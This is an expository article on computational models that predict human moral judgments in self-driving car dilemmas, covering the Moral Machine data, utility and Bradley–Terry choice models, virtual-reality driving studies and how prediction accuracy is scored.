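# Predicting human moral judgments in autonomous vehicle dilemmas with computational models of values

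## The dilemmas, the data and what is being predicted

An autonomous vehicle dilemma is a described or simulated crash in which a self-driving car must hit one of two parties (or a barrier, if one of the parties is inside the car). In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put such questions to the public on a website called the Moral Machine and collected about 40 million answers. A computational model of values predicts from a description of a dilemma that a particular person will let the car go straight on, for example, or that 80% of a population will. The modeller estimates from past choices how much people care about the things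 that differ between the two outcomes, and assumes that this will be much the same next time.

### The trolley problem and two ways of judging

Autonomous vehicle dilemmas take their form from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can steer it onto another track where it will kill one. Most people approve of steering, but most disapprove when the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the tram's path, although one person dies in both cases. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) describe the Moral Machine as a systematic variation on this problem. It changes who stands on each track as well as how many.

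Philosophers use such pairs of cases to distinguish two ways of judging. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. In utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, those results are measured by the total welfare of everyone affected, and a simple count of lives gives the same answer for the tram and the footbridge. In rule-based (or deontological) ethics, some acts are wrong even when their results are better, for example deliberately killing one person as a means of saving others.

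The models combine consequentialist and rule-based ethics. Most assume that people add up the value of each outcome and lean towards the larger total, which is consequentialist in form. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes one Moral Machine model whose builders assumed that respondents decide in a utilitarian fashion, then inferred the utility that respondents attach to the characteristics of potential victims. But two of the factors that the Moral Machine varies, whether pedestrians are obeying the signal and whether the car has to swerve to hit them, have more to do with rules than with results. Including them in the same sum makes a hybrid that few philosophers would defend as a moral theory, though it may predict well enough. The same paper objects that respondents may be answering out of personal desire or prejudice rather than from values such as equality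 and justice. This matters less for prediction, because a "value" in these models means whatever preferences can be inferred from people's choices.

### Inside the Moral Machine

Visitors to the site answered 13 dilemmas per session. Each dilemma showed the two outcomes as pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor clicked on one. Each side had one to five characters, drawn from twenty types: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, male and female athletes, executives and doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

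One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other twelve tested six attributes of the characters, two dilemmas apiece:

- **Species:** pets against the same number of people.
- **Number:** the same group on both sides, with extra characters added to one.
- **Age:** children, adults and elderly people, with each character facing an older or younger one of the same sex.
- **Gender:** female characters against their male counterparts.
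- **Fitness:** large people, ordinary adults and athletes, again in matched pairs.
- **Social status:** homeless people and criminals at the bottom, executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. For the main analysis Awad and colleagues kept only the cleaner contrast between homeless people and executives.

The site also randomised three attributes of the situation: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the choice was between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians had a green signal, a red one or none. No choice was between two groups of passengers, since that would have required a second car.

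This makes about 26 million possible dilemmas, spread very unevenly across the attributes. Awad and colleagues count only 461 combinations of characters for the age attribute and 1,168,629 for the number attribute, before the situational attributes multiply each figure by 18. Two in every thirteen answers concern age, so 40 million answers give roughly 700 for each distinct age dilemma, which is plenty to estimate the share of respondents who chose each outcome. The same calculation for number dilemmas gives less than one answer each, so researchers need a model to predict how people would respond to most of them.

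The design also simplified the dilemmas by making every outcome a certain death and leaving no doubt about who each character was. Respondents who wanted the car to treat both parties alike could not say so, though Bigman and Gray found in *Life and death decisions* that most people preferred the car to ignore traits such as gender when given that option. A smaller problem is that respondents saw icons, with a written description only if they clicked for it. The attributes had larger effects among those who clicked, so some of the others probably missed that a figure was, say, a doctor. A model that works from the labels uses information that these respondents did not take in.

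### Who answered

The answers came from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, using ten languages. *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018) dates the collection from 23 June 2016 to 20 December 2017. The average respondent supplied about 17 answers, so although the dataset is very large overall, it contains little information about almost any individual's view of the nine attributes.

Respondents chose to visit the site rather than being sampled. Of the 586,000 for whom Rahwan reports demographic details, 27% were women. Most respondents were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, adds that the data come mostly from people in Western countries. This affects any "worldwide" figure because Awad and colleagues found clusters of countries with different preferences.

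Awad and colleagues tested how much the skew distorts the results in the United States, where they could re-weight respondents to match census survey data on age, gender, income and education. The five strongest effects kept their order and changed only slightly. The exception was the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was already weak. The check is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that, for example, young women who seek out a website about self-driving car dilemmas answer as other young women would, and re-weighting cannot test that. It also covers only one of the 130 countries with enough respondents to analyse.

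### Average effects

To summarise the answers, Awad and colleagues used the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: how much one attribute changes the chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. For age it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}, s) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}, s)\big]$$

where $s$ stands for a setting of the other attributes and $p(s)$ for the weight given to that setting.

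Suppose there are only two settings. When there is no crossing signal, 90 respondents in 100 spare the young party and 10 spare the old one, a difference of 0.80. When the young party is crossing on red, 60 spare the young and 40 spare the old, a difference of 0.20. If both settings count equally, the AMCE is 0.50. If the red-light setting were three times as common, the AMCE would be 0.35, even though the responses within each setting stayed the same. The Moral Machine showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them, so Awad and colleagues re-weighted the answers to keep this mix from affecting the estimates.

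The results still depend partly on the design of the dilemmas. In the main data, an age dilemma always set younger characters against older ones. Awad and colleagues expected that if dilemmas with similar groups on both sides made up an equal share of the data, the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species would halve, while the effects of swerving, legality and being a passenger would grow. An AMCE measures how much an attribute affects choices within a particular set of questions, so it should not be treated as a constant of human psychology.

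Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The age effect, which is the probability of sparing the younger side minus that of sparing the older side, was 0.49. Since someone younger always faced someone older, the two probabilities add up to one, so respondents spared the younger side about 75% of the time. They had a moderate preference for pedestrians who cross legally, and clear but weaker ones for executives over homeless people, athletes over large people, and women over men. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course rather than intervening, at 0.06, or about 53% against 47%. This is the Moral Machine's measure of omission bias, averaged over all respondents.

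Awad and colleagues also used the random dilemmas to estimate effects for single characters. Replacing a lone adult with a girl raised the chance of being spared by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16. The baby in the stroller had the highest estimate, and the criminal's was lower than the dog's. The cat's effect is surprisingly small compared with the species effect, which is the largest of the nine, probably because the comparisons differ. A species dilemma sets people against an equal number of pets, but in a random dilemma the lone character may face five others, in which case an adult is also unlikely to be spared.

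In the dilemma of the car with the failed brakes, three people die either way, and each side has two males and one female, so number and gender do not favour either side. Age and the slight preference for staying on course both favour the passengers, and only the weak preference for pedestrians favours swerving. The elderly pedestrians are also jaywalking, which presumably counts against them, although the legality effect was measured only in dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Most respondents probably let the car go straight on, but the nine averages are not enough to tell whether that means 60% or 90% of them.

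### Three targets of prediction

A modeller can try to predict one person's next choice, the share of a population that will choose an outcome, or the average effect of an attribute. Published results cover all three, and readers can easily mistake a good score on one for a good score on another.

Suppose 75% of a population would spare the younger party in some dilemma. A model that outputs 75% is perfect for the population, but with no other information, its best guess at each person's choice will still be wrong for one person in four. A model that always predicts the majority's choice is right for three people in four, but as a population forecast it implies that 100% would spare the younger party, which is 25 points too high.

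Predicting individuals better requires information about them, and demographics supply little of it. Awad and colleagues looked at respondents' age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1 or reversed its direction. Individuals can still differ, because respondents were free to weigh all nine attributes or to adopt a simple rule such as always letting the car stay on course. Someone who sticks to that rule is almost perfectly predictable after a handful of dilemmas, but neither their age nor the worldwide averages would have revealed it. A person's own earlier answers are better evidence, although there are few of them.

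Average effects also discard information about how choices vary between settings. In the worked example, shares of 90% and 60% gave an AMCE of 0.50, but shares of 75% in both settings would give the same value. A model that predicted 75% in both would match the average exactly and be off by 15 percentage points in each setting.

In real data, the share of respondents who save the young varies with who is crossing legally and which side the car is on. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal et al., 2019) tabulates Moral Machine answers for matched dilemmas between young and old female characters. When the young were crossing legally and the car was on the old characters' side, 94% of respondents saved the young. When the young were crossing illegally and the car was on their side, 66% did. Each figure is based on more than 11,000 answers, so chance does not explain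 the difference. A prediction of 75% for both cases, based on the worldwide age effect, would be 19 points too low in the first and 9 points too high in the second.

The same caution applies when the nine AMCEs themselves are the target. Takemoto computes them for a language model, measures their distance from the human AMCEs, and treats a short distance as close agreement with human preferences. This agreement is on average, so a model can match the human AMCEs and still choose differently from people in individual dilemmas.

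Correct shares for every dilemma, averaged with the right weights, must give the correct AMCE. A model that predicts most individual answers correctly can still get the AMCE wrong. In the worked example, a model that always predicts the majority's choice would spare the young in both settings and be right about 75% of individual answers, but the AMCE computed from its predictions would be 1.00, twice the true value.

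## Turning a dilemma into a predicted choice

The basic model gives each of the two outcomes a single number, its utility, and converts the difference in utility into the probability that a person will choose one outcome over the other. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues developed this model for the Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), and researchers were still fitting versions of it to the Moral Machine data in 2026.

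### From characters to features

Kim and colleagues first describe each outcome with 24 numbers, most of which record how many characters of a given type survive. The rest cover the situation, such as how many of the survivors were crossing on red. In the dilemma of the car with failed brakes, swerving saves the pedestrians, so that outcome's list has a 2 for old men, a 1 for old women and a 3 for people crossing on red. Staying on course saves the passengers, so its list has a 1 each for men, women and boys.

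The next step regroups these counts into features that several characters share. A female doctor counts once under "female" and once under "doctor". Kim and colleagues do this with a table of ones and zeros, $A$, which has a row for each of 18 features and a column for each of the 24 counts. If $\Theta$ is the list of counts, the list of features is

$$F(\Theta) = A\Theta$$

The two old men and the old woman now all count under "old", which gives a 3.

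Regrouping lets the model learn from less data, because any choice that involves a girl or a female athlete also helps estimate the weight on "female". It also requires assuming that being a doctor adds the same amount to a woman's value as to a man's. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) instead keeps all twenty characters as separate features, alongside four for the situation (intervention, barrier, crossing signal and number of characters). A female doctor then has a separate weight, which the modeller has to estimate from the dilemmas in which she appears.

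### From features to a probability

The utility of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight:

$$u(\Theta) = w_1F_1 + w_2F_2 + \dots + w_DF_D$$

If $\Theta_1$ is the outcome of swerving and $\Theta_0$ the outcome of staying on course, the logistic choice rule gives the probability that a respondent will choose to swerve:

$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}, \qquad U = u(\Theta_1)-u(\Theta_0)$$

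Here is the failed-brakes dilemma with made-up weights:

| Feature | Swerve | Stay | Difference | Weight | Contribution to $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People saved | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Female | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Elderly | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Children | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Passengers | 0 | 3 | −3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Crossing on red | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Car swerves | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
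| **Total** | | | | | **−2.2** |

With $U = -2.2$, the probability of swerving is $1/(1+e^{2.2})$, or 10%, so the model predicts that 90% of respondents will let the car go straight on. If the two outcomes had equal utility, the model would predict a 50% share for each. If one outcome's utility is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of respondents will choose it. That share rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

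Because the curve flattens towards the ends, the same feature can shift the probability a lot in a close dilemma and hardly at all in a lopsided one. This can help explain why Agrawal and colleagues found, in matched dilemmas, that 94% of respondents saved the young characters in one setting and 66% in another. Those shares correspond to utility differences of 2.75 and 0.66. An additive model fits both if the preference for the young is worth 1.71, and if legality and the car's course together add 1.04 in the first setting and subtract 1.04 in the second. Shares that vary between settings therefore don't by themselves show that features interact.

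Only the difference between the two utilities affects the prediction. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, SAS's documentation for a statistical program, states that adding a constant to the utilities of all the alternatives does not change the choice. The three lives saved either way therefore cancel and contribute nothing to $U$. For the same reason, a modeller with data only on dilemmas with equal numbers of lives on each side could not estimate the weight on an extra life.

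So a weight also has meaning only relative to a baseline. The table has no row for men because the weight on women is measured relative to men. If a modeller added a row for men with a weight of 1.0, lowered the weight on people to 0 and raised the weight on women to 1.1, every prediction about people would stay the same.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the choice rule by $e^{u(\Theta_1)}$ gives its Bradley–Terry form:

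$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{e^{u(\Theta_1)}}{e^{u(\Theta_1)}+e^{u(\Theta_0)}}$$

Statisticians use this form to rank sports teams from match results. Each team has a strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both teams' strengths. Here the competitors are crash outcomes, and their strengths come from the weighted features. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model with 24 weights to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries. *The End Justifies the Mean* uses the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution.

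Some evidence suggests that people find a dilemma harder when the utility difference between its options is small. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American respondents, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer to decide when the model's probability was close to 50%. They had not used response times to estimate the model's weights, so this is a modest independent check.

### Strong values or consistent answers?

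Respondents do not always pick the outcome that they value more. They waver, misread a picture or click on the wrong side, and the logistic rule treats all of this as random noise. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, writes the rule with an extra number, $\mu$, which grows as the noise shrinks. For two outcomes it becomes

$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu U}}$$

When $\mu$ is zero, both outcomes are equally likely to be chosen. As $\mu$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher utility approaches 1. But $\mu$ enters the formula only as a multiplier of the weights, so only their product can be estimated from the data. Modellers usually set $\mu$ to 1, so any difference in consistency shows up in the weights.

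In the failed-brakes example, doubling every weight cuts the predicted share who swerve from 10% to 1%, while halving every weight raises it to 25%. Someone who cares strongly about age but answers carelessly can end up with the same weights as someone who cares mildly and never makes a mistake. Ratios of weights are safer to compare because $\mu$ cancels out. With the weights in the table, saving a boy is worth 1.8 times as much as saving a man, however noisy the answers are.

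When a modeller pools many people's answers, disagreement between people also acts as noise. If three-quarters of a population always save the young and one quarter always save the old, the fitted difference between young and old is about 1.1. The result would be the same if every person saved the young 75% of the time. To tell these cases apart, a model needs weights that differ between people.

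### Values of life in a virtual car

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) tested whether an even simpler model could predict people's choices by assigning a single number, or "value of life", to each thing a car might hit.

Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driver's seat of a virtual car. As it drove down a suburban road, two obstacles emerged from a wall of fog, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, but they could not brake. The 17 obstacles were objects, animals, people and groups, and an empty lane was included as an eighteenth option to reveal mistakes. Each participant had nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. After excluding four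 people, the researchers had 909 trials for each time limit.

They pooled everyone's choices and fitted three logistic models, each with one term for the lane in which the car started and another for a general preference for left or right. The pairing model has a separate parameter for each of the 153 possible pairs, such as boy against woman, which makes 155 in all. It can represent any pattern of preferences, even a circular one. The obstacle model has one value for each of the 18 obstacles and so 20 parameters. It computes

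$$X = \omega_{\text{right}} - \omega_{\text{left}} + s\,\omega_s + \omega_b$$

and applies the logistic rule to $X$ to get the probability that the participant drives in the left lane and hits whatever is there. The first two terms are the values of the obstacles on the right and left, $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the starting lane, $\omega_s$ is the weight on that lane and $\omega_b$ is the general lane preference. The cluster model has only five values (for the empty lane, objects, animals, single humans and groups) and 7 parameters.

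The table gives each model's held-out accuracy and BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. A lower BIC is better. The last two rows are cluster models with one or both lane terms removed.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 s | BIC, 4 s | Accuracy, 1 s | BIC, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 1,349 | 78.8% | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 557 | 80.8% | 771 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 497 | 80.5% | 691 |
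| Cluster, starting lane only | 6 | 91.2% | 492 | 80.5% | 685 |
| Cluster, no lane terms | 5 | 86.4% | 500 | 82.3% | 679 |

The pairing model had the worst BIC because it had only about six trials for each pair. In the four-second condition, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat, which is more likely to be chance than a considered preference. The obstacle model cannot represent such a cycle, and its predictions were slightly better.

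More surprisingly, the cluster model did about as well as the obstacle model, even though it gives a boy, a man and a woman the same value. When the choice is between two single people, only the lane terms affect its prediction. Most of its 91% accuracy must come from easier choices, such as a person against an animal, so the figure is poor evidence of how well it predicts choices between people. Sütfeld and colleagues also excluded three participants because their choices were the opposite of the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. This raised the reported accuracy, but by at most about three points because so few people were excluded.

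With four seconds to decide, participants showed an omission bias. The weight on the starting lane had a size of 0.47, which means a 62% chance of staying put when the two obstacles have equal values. When the values differ by 3, the starting lane only moves the chance of sparing the more valuable obstacle between 93% and 97%. (The published weight is −0.47, which Sütfeld and colleagues interpret as reluctance to switch. In the formula as they print it, a negative weight would favour switching, so they presumably coded the lanes the other way round when they fitted the model.)

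The bias disappeared when participants had one second. They also made more mistakes. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane in 12.0% of trials, up from 2.8%. The range of the obstacle values shrank by half. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people's moral decisions had become less clear-cut or whether they had pressed the wrong key more often. This is the problem of separating $\mu$ from the weights. A rough calculation suggests that slips could explain much of the change, since avoiding a lone obstacle 97.2% of the time corresponds to a utility difference of 3.5, and avoiding it 88.0% of the time to a difference of 2.0.

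### A boy, a man and a woman

In the four-second condition the obstacle model gave the boy a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. Leaving the lane terms aside, the chance that a participant spares the boy when the two face each other is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.76-2.12)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.64}} = 65.5\%$$

The woman's value was 1.79, slightly below the man's, so the same calculation gives a 41.8% chance that a participant sacrifices the man to spare her. In the direct trials, participants sacrificed him four times out of five.

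Five trials are too few to show that the prediction was badly wrong. If the true chance of a sacrifice were 41.8%, four or five sacrifices in five trials would happen about 10% of the time. In the one-second condition, participants spared the man in four of seven trials.

The 41.8% is also uncertain. Each obstacle appeared in about 100 of the four-second trials, so the man was paired with something other than the woman in about 95 of his. Nearly everyone spares a human over an object or an animal, and a couple of slips in those trials could decide which of the two adults gets the higher value.

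A later experiment by the same group supports the result of the direct trials. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, collected many more choices between people, mainly to compare virtual reality with text. Participants spared women in about 60% of cases, children in about 90% and elderly people in about 10%. Differences between people clearly affect these choices, and the cluster model could leave them out in 2017 only because so few choices in that experiment depended on them.

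### Keeling's objections and the reply

Sütfeld and colleagues argued that moral judgments depend so heavily on context that an ethical model for self-driving cars should rest on human decisions made in the same context. In a commentary on the study, Keeling (2017) raised two objections. First, Keeling thought the argument needed particularism, the view that right and wrong have no general principles, and this view does not follow even if people's intuitions vary with context. Second, even if particularism is true, split-second reactions are a strange guide to what a car ought to do, because how people behave does not settle how cars should behave. Engineers also have time to think, unlike a driver about to crash, and could start from a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

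In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) replied that they were describing behaviour and did not need a view on particularism. They argued that if context affects decisions, experiments on traffic decisions should simulate traffic. They also did not want cars to copy people unreflectively. Because each weight in the model has a plain meaning, someone could change it, remove a factor to comply with the law, or add a higher-level rule that overrides the model. They added that people disagree about which moral theory is best, and that a utilitarian car might aim for the cyclist who is wearing a helmet.

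The first objection doesn't affect prediction, since a model can forecast choices whether or not general moral principles exist. The second raises a question about which judgments the model predicts. Sütfeld and colleagues take the consistency of the four-second choices as a sign that critical thinking had not broken down. But people would probably spare a human over a goat with or without time to think, and there were too few trials of the harder choices between two humans to tell.

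### The same formula with other features

The formula can also take inputs other than characters. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) used six attributes of a crash: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's moral responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim has had, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. The first five had ranked highest in earlier experiments. Participants suggested environmental harm in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), in which 100 people rated how relevant various attributes were to a range of traffic scenarios. Each attribute has four levels. For responsibility, they range from someone who ran into the road without looking to someone pushed there by an outside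 force.

The participants were 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students. Each read 24 descriptions of two possible actions and, for each description, chose one action or answered "no choice". The model calculates the probability of each of the three answers by raising $e$ to that answer's utility and dividing by the sum of the three exponentials, which extends the Bradley–Terry form to more than two options.

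In one example, both options cause a minor injury and low distress, and neither victim was to blame for being in the road. Option 1 harms someone over 80, involves a minor traffic violation and does great environmental damage. Option 2 harms someone aged 20 to 49, involves a severe traffic violation and does little environmental damage. Adding up the published weights, with a constant for each answer, gives utilities of −1.51 for option 1, −1.10 for option 2 and −3.48 for no choice. The predicted shares are 38%, 57% and 5%.

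These weights come from the first version of the model, which had a weight for nearly every level of every attribute and a constant for each answer. Since an option always has exactly one level of each attribute, many different sets of weights give the same predictions. This is probably one reason Gros and colleagues found so many pairs of weights with correlations above 0.8, which led them to cut each model to about 14 parameters. In scenarios with severe harm, severe injury had a weight of +0.45 and death −0.70. Because other sets of weights would give the same predictions, only the difference of 1.15 between these two is meaningful, and the positive weight doesn't mean that participants favored severe injury.

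Gros and colleagues fitted separate weights for scenarios with severe and mild harm, and concluded that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. The difference between a fully responsible victim and one with no responsibility was 1.89 in the severe scenarios and 0.49 in the mild ones. More consistent answers in the severe scenarios would not seem to explain this pattern by themselves, because they should have increased the other differences too. The difference between moderate distress and severe trauma instead fell from 1.46 in the mild scenarios to 0.55 in the severe ones.

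On held-out choices, the simplified model was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% over five rounds of testing, which excluded "no choice" answers (3.4% of the total). This accuracy is far below the 91% in the driving simulator, but the task was harder. Gros and colleagues never set death or severe injury against a minor injury or no harm, because they expected participants to pick the lesser harm whatever else was at stake. Their participants also disagreed a good deal, and a model with one set of weights for everybody cannot correctly predict two people who answer the same question differently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29.

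### What adding up values assumes

An additive model assumes that features do not interact, so crossing on red counts against a child as much as it does against an adult. But some of the Dutch participants said that responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child. A modeller can allow for this by adding a feature for the combination, such as "children crossing on red". Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that the sum has to be linear only in the features the modeller has chosen.

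However, extra features need extra data. Kim and colleagues use 18 features, which form 153 pairs, but the average Moral Machine respondent gave only about 17 answers. A modeller therefore cannot reliably estimate a separate interaction for every pair from one person's choices. Interactions are easier to detect when researchers pool answers from very many people.

Adding up the weights also gives each extra life the same value. With the weights in the failed-brakes table, the model predicts that 73% of respondents will save two men over one, and that the same 73% will save five men over four, although the first choice doubles the number of survivors and the second raises it by only a quarter. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants in another driving simulation generally spared as many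 people as possible and that other variables had limited influence. But this doesn't show whether people value a fifth life as much as a second. The obstacle model avoids the issue by giving each group its own value, and Sütfeld and colleagues left the treatment of groups to later research.

The third assumption is that all victims have a place on one scale, so enough of anything can outweigh anything else. If a person is worth 3 and a dog 0.5, seven dogs outweigh a person. Many people would refuse that trade at any number, but the Moral Machine never tested it because its dilemmas had at most five characters on each side. Gros and colleagues limit such trades with a rule that applies before the weights. If only one option causes severe harm, the model always picks the other. The rule came from a pilot study, and the main experiment could not test it because it never mixed the two levels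 of harm. A drawback of the rule is that the model will accept any traffic violation and any amount of environmental damage to turn a severe injury into a minor one.

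## Measuring how well a model predicts

Sütfeld and colleagues predicted about 92% of held-out choices correctly in the driving simulator, and Gros and colleagues predicted about 64% with their six attributes of a crash. A neural network for the Moral Machine reached 77%. These figures don't rank the models, because people agree about some dilemmas much more than about others. Even a perfect model could score 92% on one set of dilemmas and 64% on another. Researchers also use several other scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

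### Four models of two dilemmas

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) imagine two dilemmas, each answered by 100 people. In dilemma A, 60 people choose the more popular outcome, and in dilemma B, 90 do. They argue that a good model should predict the size of the majority as well as which outcome it chooses.

Suppose that the majority saves the party on the left in A and the party on the right in B. Here are the scores of four models that know nothing about who is answering:

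| Probability given to the majority answer | Accuracy | AUC | Log loss | Average error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in A, 90% in B (the true shares) | 75% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 points |
| 75% in both | 75% | 0.77 | 0.56 | 15 points |
| 99% in both | 75% | 0.77 | 1.16 | 24 points |
| 50% in both | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 25 points |

**Accuracy** is the share of choices for which the model gave the higher probability to the answer the person chose. (It is called held-out accuracy if the modeller did not use those choices to fit the model.) Without information about the respondents, the best a model can do is predict the majority answer each time. This is correct for 60 people in A and 90 in B, or 75% overall. The first three models all do this, so they have the same accuracy.

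**AUC** measures whether a model puts cases in the right order. Given a random person who saved the left party and a random person who saved the right party, AUC is the chance that the model gave "left" a higher probability in the first person's dilemma than in the second's, with ties counting as half. Here 70 people saved the left party and 130 saved the right, which makes 9,100 pairs. The first three models order 5,400 pairs correctly and 400 wrongly. In the other 3,300, both people faced the same dilemma, so the probabilities tie. The AUC is (5,400 + 1,650)/9,100, or 0.77. A model that gave "left" a probability of 2% in A and 1% in B would also score 0.77, although both probabilities are far too low.

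**Log loss** depends on the probabilities themselves. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the answer that was actually chosen in case $i$, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

With the true shares, the average loss is 0.67 in A and 0.33 in B, or 0.50 overall, and no model that ignores who is answering can do better. The model that gives 99% to both majority answers has a loss of 0.01 for each person in the majority and 4.61 for each of the 50 people in the minorities. Its average loss is 1.16, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every answer 50%. This sensitivity to confident mistakes is useful, but it also means that a few misclicks can greatly worsen the score of a model that is nearly certain.

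A model is **calibrated** if, for example, people choose the answers it gives a 75% probability about 75% of the time. The second model in the table meets this standard because 60% of people chose its favoured answer in A and 90% in B, but it is still 15 points out in each dilemma. For the Moral Machine network, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* plots the observed shares against the predicted ones and finds a best-fitting line with a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001. The ideal values are 1 and 0, so on average the network's probabilities are neither too extreme nor too close to 50%. The line does not show how far individual dilemmas lie from it.

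### Scores for averaged answers

Some studies average the answers to each dilemma and then report how much of the variance in those averages a model explains ($R^2$). This figure can be very high because averaging removes the disagreement between people. In the example, the true shares explain all the variance between the two averages but only 27% of the variance in the 200 individual answers. If researchers calculate $R^2$ as a squared correlation, a model can also score 100% even when its predictions are all 15 points too high.

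*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares the shares predicted by language models with the actual shares. It uses total variation distance, which for a question with two answers is the gap between the predicted and actual share. The distance is rescaled so that a perfect prediction scores 100 and a model that gives every answer the same probability scores 0. In the example, giving 75% to both majority answers scores 40, and giving 99% to both scores 4. The 99% model is therefore slightly better by this measure than one that gives both answers equal probability, though log loss ranks it far below.

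Takemoto compares average effects instead of shares. If $a_k$ is a language model's AMCE for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one, the distance between the two profiles is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(a_k-h_k)^2}$$

A model that is off by 0.1 on all nine attributes is at the same distance, 0.3, as a model that matches people on eight attributes and is off by 0.3 on the ninth. The distance also does not show whether a model reverses a human preference. People slightly prefer letting the car stay on course, with an AMCE of 0.06. A language model with an AMCE of −0.04 would have the opposite preference, but this error would add the same amount to the distance as an age effect of 0.59 instead of the human 0.49.

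### The best score available

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model's score means little until one knows the best achievable score. For example, an accuracy of 55% would be impressive for predicting stock prices from past returns but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. The paper defines irreducible error as the error that remains after the best possible use of the available features. It estimates this error with a lookup table, which has no theory of behaviour and stores the best prediction for each distinct case.

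The empirical upper bound for the Moral Machine is the accuracy of a table that predicts, for each dilemma, the answer most respondents gave. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* puts this bound at 80.4%, compared with 76.8% for the neural network.

The true ceiling for models that see only the dilemma is probably lower, because the researchers tested the table on the same answers they used to build it. If a dilemma splits the population exactly in half, no such model can expect to be right more than 50% of the time. But if only three people have answered it, at least two of them must agree, and the table will be right for 75% of them on average. This figure falls to 62% with ten respondents and 54% with 100, while with only one respondent the table is always right.

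Faulty data can raise the bound as well. In one Moral Machine dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents supposedly let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans. The researchers attributed the odd result to noise, but the lookup table still scores 99.4% on that dilemma.

Fudenberg and colleagues use cross-validation so that they don't score the table on the same data they used to build it. They divide the data into ten parts, build the table from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that measuring completeness this way requires cross-validation for the irreducible error as well as for the model's own error. However, a cross-validated table can underestimate the ceiling when there are few answers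 per case, because it will often store the wrong majority answer. The pairing model from the driving simulator is close to a lookup table, and it did slightly worse on held-out trials than the simpler obstacle model, so it was not the ceiling.

Once there is an estimate of the ceiling, a modeller can calculate what Fudenberg and colleagues call completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

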